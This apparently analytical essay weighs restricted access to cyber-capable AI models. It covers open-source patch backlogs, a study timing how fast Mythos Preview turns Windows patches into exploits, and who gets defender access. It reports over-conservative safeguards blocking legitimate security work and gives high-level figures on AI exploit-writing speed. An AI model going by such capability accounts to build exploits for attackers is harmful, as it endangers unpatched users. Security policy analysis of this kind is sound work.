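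S could be lower than these guesses if criminals find open-weight models awkward to use. Some of the attackers Anthropic caught went to a lot of trouble to get Claude, presumably because they thought the free alternatives were worse. But Anthropic can only see attackers who chose Claude, so its report leaves out those who are happy with a private copy of Kimi or GLM.

The argument that weaker models suffice fits extortion gangs and hacktivists best. A gang that wants money can attack any company that hasn't patched its software, and move on if a target is too well defended. Restricting the strongest models should barely affect such gangs until ordinary companies are much better protected.

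Intelligence agencies and spyware makers often need exploits for well-defended systems because they want access to a particular minister's phone or ministry's network and can't switch to an easier target. The capability gap matters most to them, but the richest also have the best substitutes, since they employ people who can write exploits or can buy exploits from brokers. A model like Astra would mainly save them time and money rather than give them a new ability.

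Restriction probably makes the most difference to attackers who have a difficult target but no exploit developers of their own. These might include a smaller state's security service, a new spyware company or a ransomware group that wants to attack a bank. A permissive version of Astra could give them a capability they can't easily hire or download yet. The Changsha group had already gained some of that capability with public models, and its members will presumably try the next good open-weight model.

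## Does the delay let defenders fix software first?

The developers also hope that restriction will give defenders a head start over attackers. Approved defenders would use the restricted model to find software flaws, the software's makers would patch them, and users would install the patches. Attackers who later got a similar model would find fewer flaws to exploit. The formula omits this benefit because it does not account for the possibility that a substitute model is worth less to attackers if it arrives late.

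The argument depends on every step finishing in time. The published numbers cover finding flaws much better than fixing them.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The best figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The table combines data from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for these scans, its May update, and a dashboard extract posted by Openwall (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
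|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (rated high or critical) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not published | Not published |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainers don't intend to fix.

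Much of the delay happens before maintainers hear about a flaw. By November, about 28,000 candidate flaws had neither undergone outside review nor reached a maintainer. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Some of the rest didn't need a report, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it and its partners lack capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without outside review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

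Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. At that rate, about 23 patches a week, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some of those reports are wrong and more than two-thirds of all the reports went out after May. Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average. But that average left out the slow patches that maintainers hadn't finished yet, so the true average is probably longer.

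### Did the fixes stall?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September. The security company took this figure from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's figure of 629 also includes findings that have been fixed but aren't yet marked as fixed in the ledger.

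The two sources had already diverged in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. The dashboard total then rose by 208 and the ledger total by 15, so although patching was slow, it probably didn't stall.

Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is evidence that other people are finding the flaws first. VulnCheck also treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign of this, but they are weaker evidence because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own.

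The criticism about maintainers' workload is stronger. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. A volunteer who has to read 19 wrong reports has less time to fix the real flaws. Claude also overstates severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

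Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public since late October because it was receiving so many. Attackers can read those reports before a patch exists.

### Partners' own software, and OpenAI's projects

Anthropic's roughly 50 original partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, mostly in software they control. Anthropic hasn't published how many of these flaws the partners confirmed or patched, or how many of the patches users installed, so outsiders have only individual examples of fixes. The best example is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6.

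Companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can. Customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times the open-source total for the whole period to November. This is encouraging for defenders but slightly weakens the case for restriction, because much of the fixing didn't need a restricted model. The security writer Schneier goes further, denying in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest it is better, though Mozilla may also have improved its methods between the two tests.

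OpenAI's open-source work is smaller than Anthropic's but has a higher completion rate. By August, OpenAI was reviewing 41 projects and had identified 858 issues. It had produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. OpenAI sends maintainers a tested fix instead of only a report, which probably helps, and it had far fewer projects to handle than Anthropic's 680.

In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and drafted a patch for each. Each flaw would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly, but they were already under strain. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears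 record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes them as saying they were "completely overwhelmed".

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published installation figures either, so nobody outside the two companies can measure installation, which is the last step before users are safer.

### A patch shows attackers where to look

When a software maker releases a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new. The changed lines usually show where the flaw was, and an attacker can use them to write an exploit that works on every machine without the patch. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day, because defenders have had some number of days, N, to fix it.

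Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take experts weeks. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could do it. They chose 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026. For each flaw, the models received the vulnerable and patched programs, a list of the changed functions, and Microsoft's short public advisory, but no source code. The models then worked on a live copy of the vulnerable system as a user with few privileges.

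| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview first crashes Windows using one of the flaws | 31 minutes |
| It has done so for 18 of the 21 flaws | Within 6 hours |
| It has written full exploits for eight of them | Within 18 hours |
| A patch reaches 90% of devices on Microsoft's Autopatch service | 7 days |
| Autopatch forces devices to restart | 11 days |

The 18-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek. Mythos took 31 minutes to write a program that crashed the system, which Axios reported as an exploit. A crash shows that the model has found the flaw and can trigger it. A full exploit, which gave the user complete control, took longer and cost about $2,000 on average. The times also exclude about two hours of preparing the files. An attacker would already need access to the machine, because all 21 flaws only raise the privileges of someone who has it.

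Even with those corrections, the model finished in less than a day and the patches took a week or more to reach most devices. Xiao and colleagues think Autopatch is among the faster systems. Medical devices and industrial equipment can wait much longer for a maintenance window.

Another problem is that open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they release it to users. For the 18 Firefox flaws in the same study, the median gap was 19 days. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit for one of them in just under an hour, although the test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, not the full browser. Some fixes never reach the versions people use. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls these omissions "backport gaps" (Bressers, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, 2026). Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may not be enough either. Anil Madhavapeddy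 argues that AI agents can build exploits from small public clues (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

A programme that produces thousands of patches also gives attackers hints about thousands of flaws. This is probably the best reason to restrict Mythos while users install the patches. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8, the strongest public Claude model at the time, crashed Windows with 15 of the 21 flaws but never completed an exploit. An attacker without Mythos would have needed to complete the exploit by hand. Restricting Mythos protects users less as open-weight models catch up.

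### 1,000 flaws and the slowest step

Suppose defenders have six months before comparable models spread. In that time they find 1,000 real flaws, reviewers confirm and report 600, and maintainers patch 300. Users install each patch on 80% of the affected machines. Attackers have then lost the equivalent of 240 flaws, or 24% of those found. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes if one of them is different.

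| Change | Found | Reported | Patched | Flaws closed, allowing for installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 240 |
| Defenders find twice as many flaws | 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 240 |
| Reviewers can handle every flaw | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 240 |
| Every user installs the patches | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Maintainers work twice as fast | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 480 |
| The head start lasts twice as long | 2,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 480 |

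A better model for finding flaws doesn't get more flaws fixed here, because the maintainers are already fully occupied. Doubling their speed fixes as many flaws as doubling the head start. If the real situation is similar, paying for more maintainers could help as much as several more months of restriction, without denying anyone access.

Closing 24% of the flaws also doesn't prevent 24% of attacks, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a company's software has five usable flaws and each has a 24% chance of being closed, the chance that all five are closed is less than one in 1,000, assuming they are independent. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five are closed is about 59%. Most of the benefit against a determined attacker therefore comes from closing the last few flaws.

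The example assumes that attackers would find the same flaws as defenders. Some evidence suggests that people using different tools do find the same ones. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a language used by many websites. The security company Wiz had also discovered these vulnerabilities independently. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the 948 Linux flaws. Overlap makes each patch more valuable, but it also means attackers may quickly find an unpatched flaw.

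For open-source software, the head start on Mythos-class models seems to have ended too soon. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Partners' own products may be much better patched, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show whether they are.

So far, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because defenders patched the important flaws in time, or because attackers had easier options.

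### Defenders without access

Defenders excluded by a restriction also lose time. They have to protect themselves with weaker tools and get no extra warning when attackers catch up.

*OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, published by Help Net Security, reports that Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. That is about 1% of the defenders who need such tools if they number 200,000, the low end of Anthropic's "hundreds of thousands". Small security firms are at a particular disadvantage because they may struggle to meet the evidence requirements or wait through a slow review. Axios also reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, which a firm with three employees can't easily do.

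How much these firms lose is hard to quantify. The security company SpecterOps, an early user of GPT-5.6-Cyber, told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its announcement, but even a much smaller advantage would matter to a competitor without access.

Volunteer maintainers often get the findings without the model, and then have to do most of the work.

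The roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, so most countries probably had no partner. Those countries still benefit from fixes to widely used software such as Firefox, but nobody in the programme is likely to scan software made for local use, such as a records system that a local company wrote for a hospital.

Even within the US government, access was uneven. Tech Brew noted that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview in April, while CISA reportedly had no access. CISA's lack of access is hard to reconcile with Glasswing's aim, since the agency helps protect critical infrastructure. The White House was reportedly arranging access for more agencies at the time.

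The safeguards on the public models also hinder defenders. Anthropic told Axios that it had made Fable 5 "deliberately more conservative" at launch, which meant its safeguards would also catch some legitimate security work. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can block defensive work. In June, the government's directive cut off all Fable and Mythos users, including approved ones.

### Credits, funds and wider tiers

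The developers accept much of this criticism and have responded mainly with money and products. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that secure open-source software, after $4 million in direct donations. It also let Claude Enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5 and said it would build the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. In October, it opened its lowest verification tier to individuals.

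OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support for open source. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* adds $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. The recipients include water systems, electricity providers and local governments, which Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes as short of money, staff and time.

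Credits help more with finding flaws and writing patches than with reviewing and installing the patches. At OpenAI's cost of $1,280 per Linux flaw, $35 million would pay for finding about 27,000 more flaws, which maintainers don't have time to fix. The money would do more good if it paid for patches, as some of Anthropic's grants are supposed to. Maintainers accepted 143 of OpenAI's 263 patches (54%), which is somewhat encouraging. But a maintainer still has to read each patch, and paying for that time takes donations or hired staff, not credits. A small water utility may benefit more from the training than from the model, because somebody has to install the patches.

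Anthropic has also responded to the backlog by offering a scanner that open-source maintainers can request for their own projects. Maintainers get the findings sooner but must check them themselves, which suits a project with paid staff better than one run by a single volunteer.

### Who should choose the defenders?

An earlier policy proposal, differential access, would make helping defenders as much a part of the plan as keeping attackers out. Its proponents want developers to choose between three approaches, depending on how dangerous the model is and how well each defender can use it safely:

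- Promote Access, for lower-risk abilities, means spreading the tool widely and helping important defenders adopt it.
- Manage Access, for medium risks, means approving users and controlling what each can do.
- Deny by Default, for the highest risks, means giving the tool to a select few.

Mythos Preview in April was close to Deny by Default, and the tiers that followed are a form of Manage Access. The proposal would also give weight to how much other people depend on a defender, so a poorly equipped water utility could be a priority even though it would do badly in an ordinary security review. Under one suggested scheme, a government or developer would keep a powerful model to itself but use it to test other organisations' defences, so the utility would learn about its weaknesses without having to run or protect the model.

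The proposal leaves a lot of power with whoever selects the organisations. At the moment that is mostly Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell the models. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them make money from dangerous capabilities while they consider going public. They could be tempted to favour large customers over those in greater need. Anthropic's stated test for Glasswing is more public-spirited. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test is a sensible way to protect the most people with a few approvals, but it would exclude a town's water supplier.

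Governments could choose who gets access instead, though the administration's approved lists in June drew similar complaints about secrecy. Anthropic could answer some of the criticism by publishing all its partners' names and its reasons for rejecting others, but a full list would also show thieves whose accounts are worth stealing.
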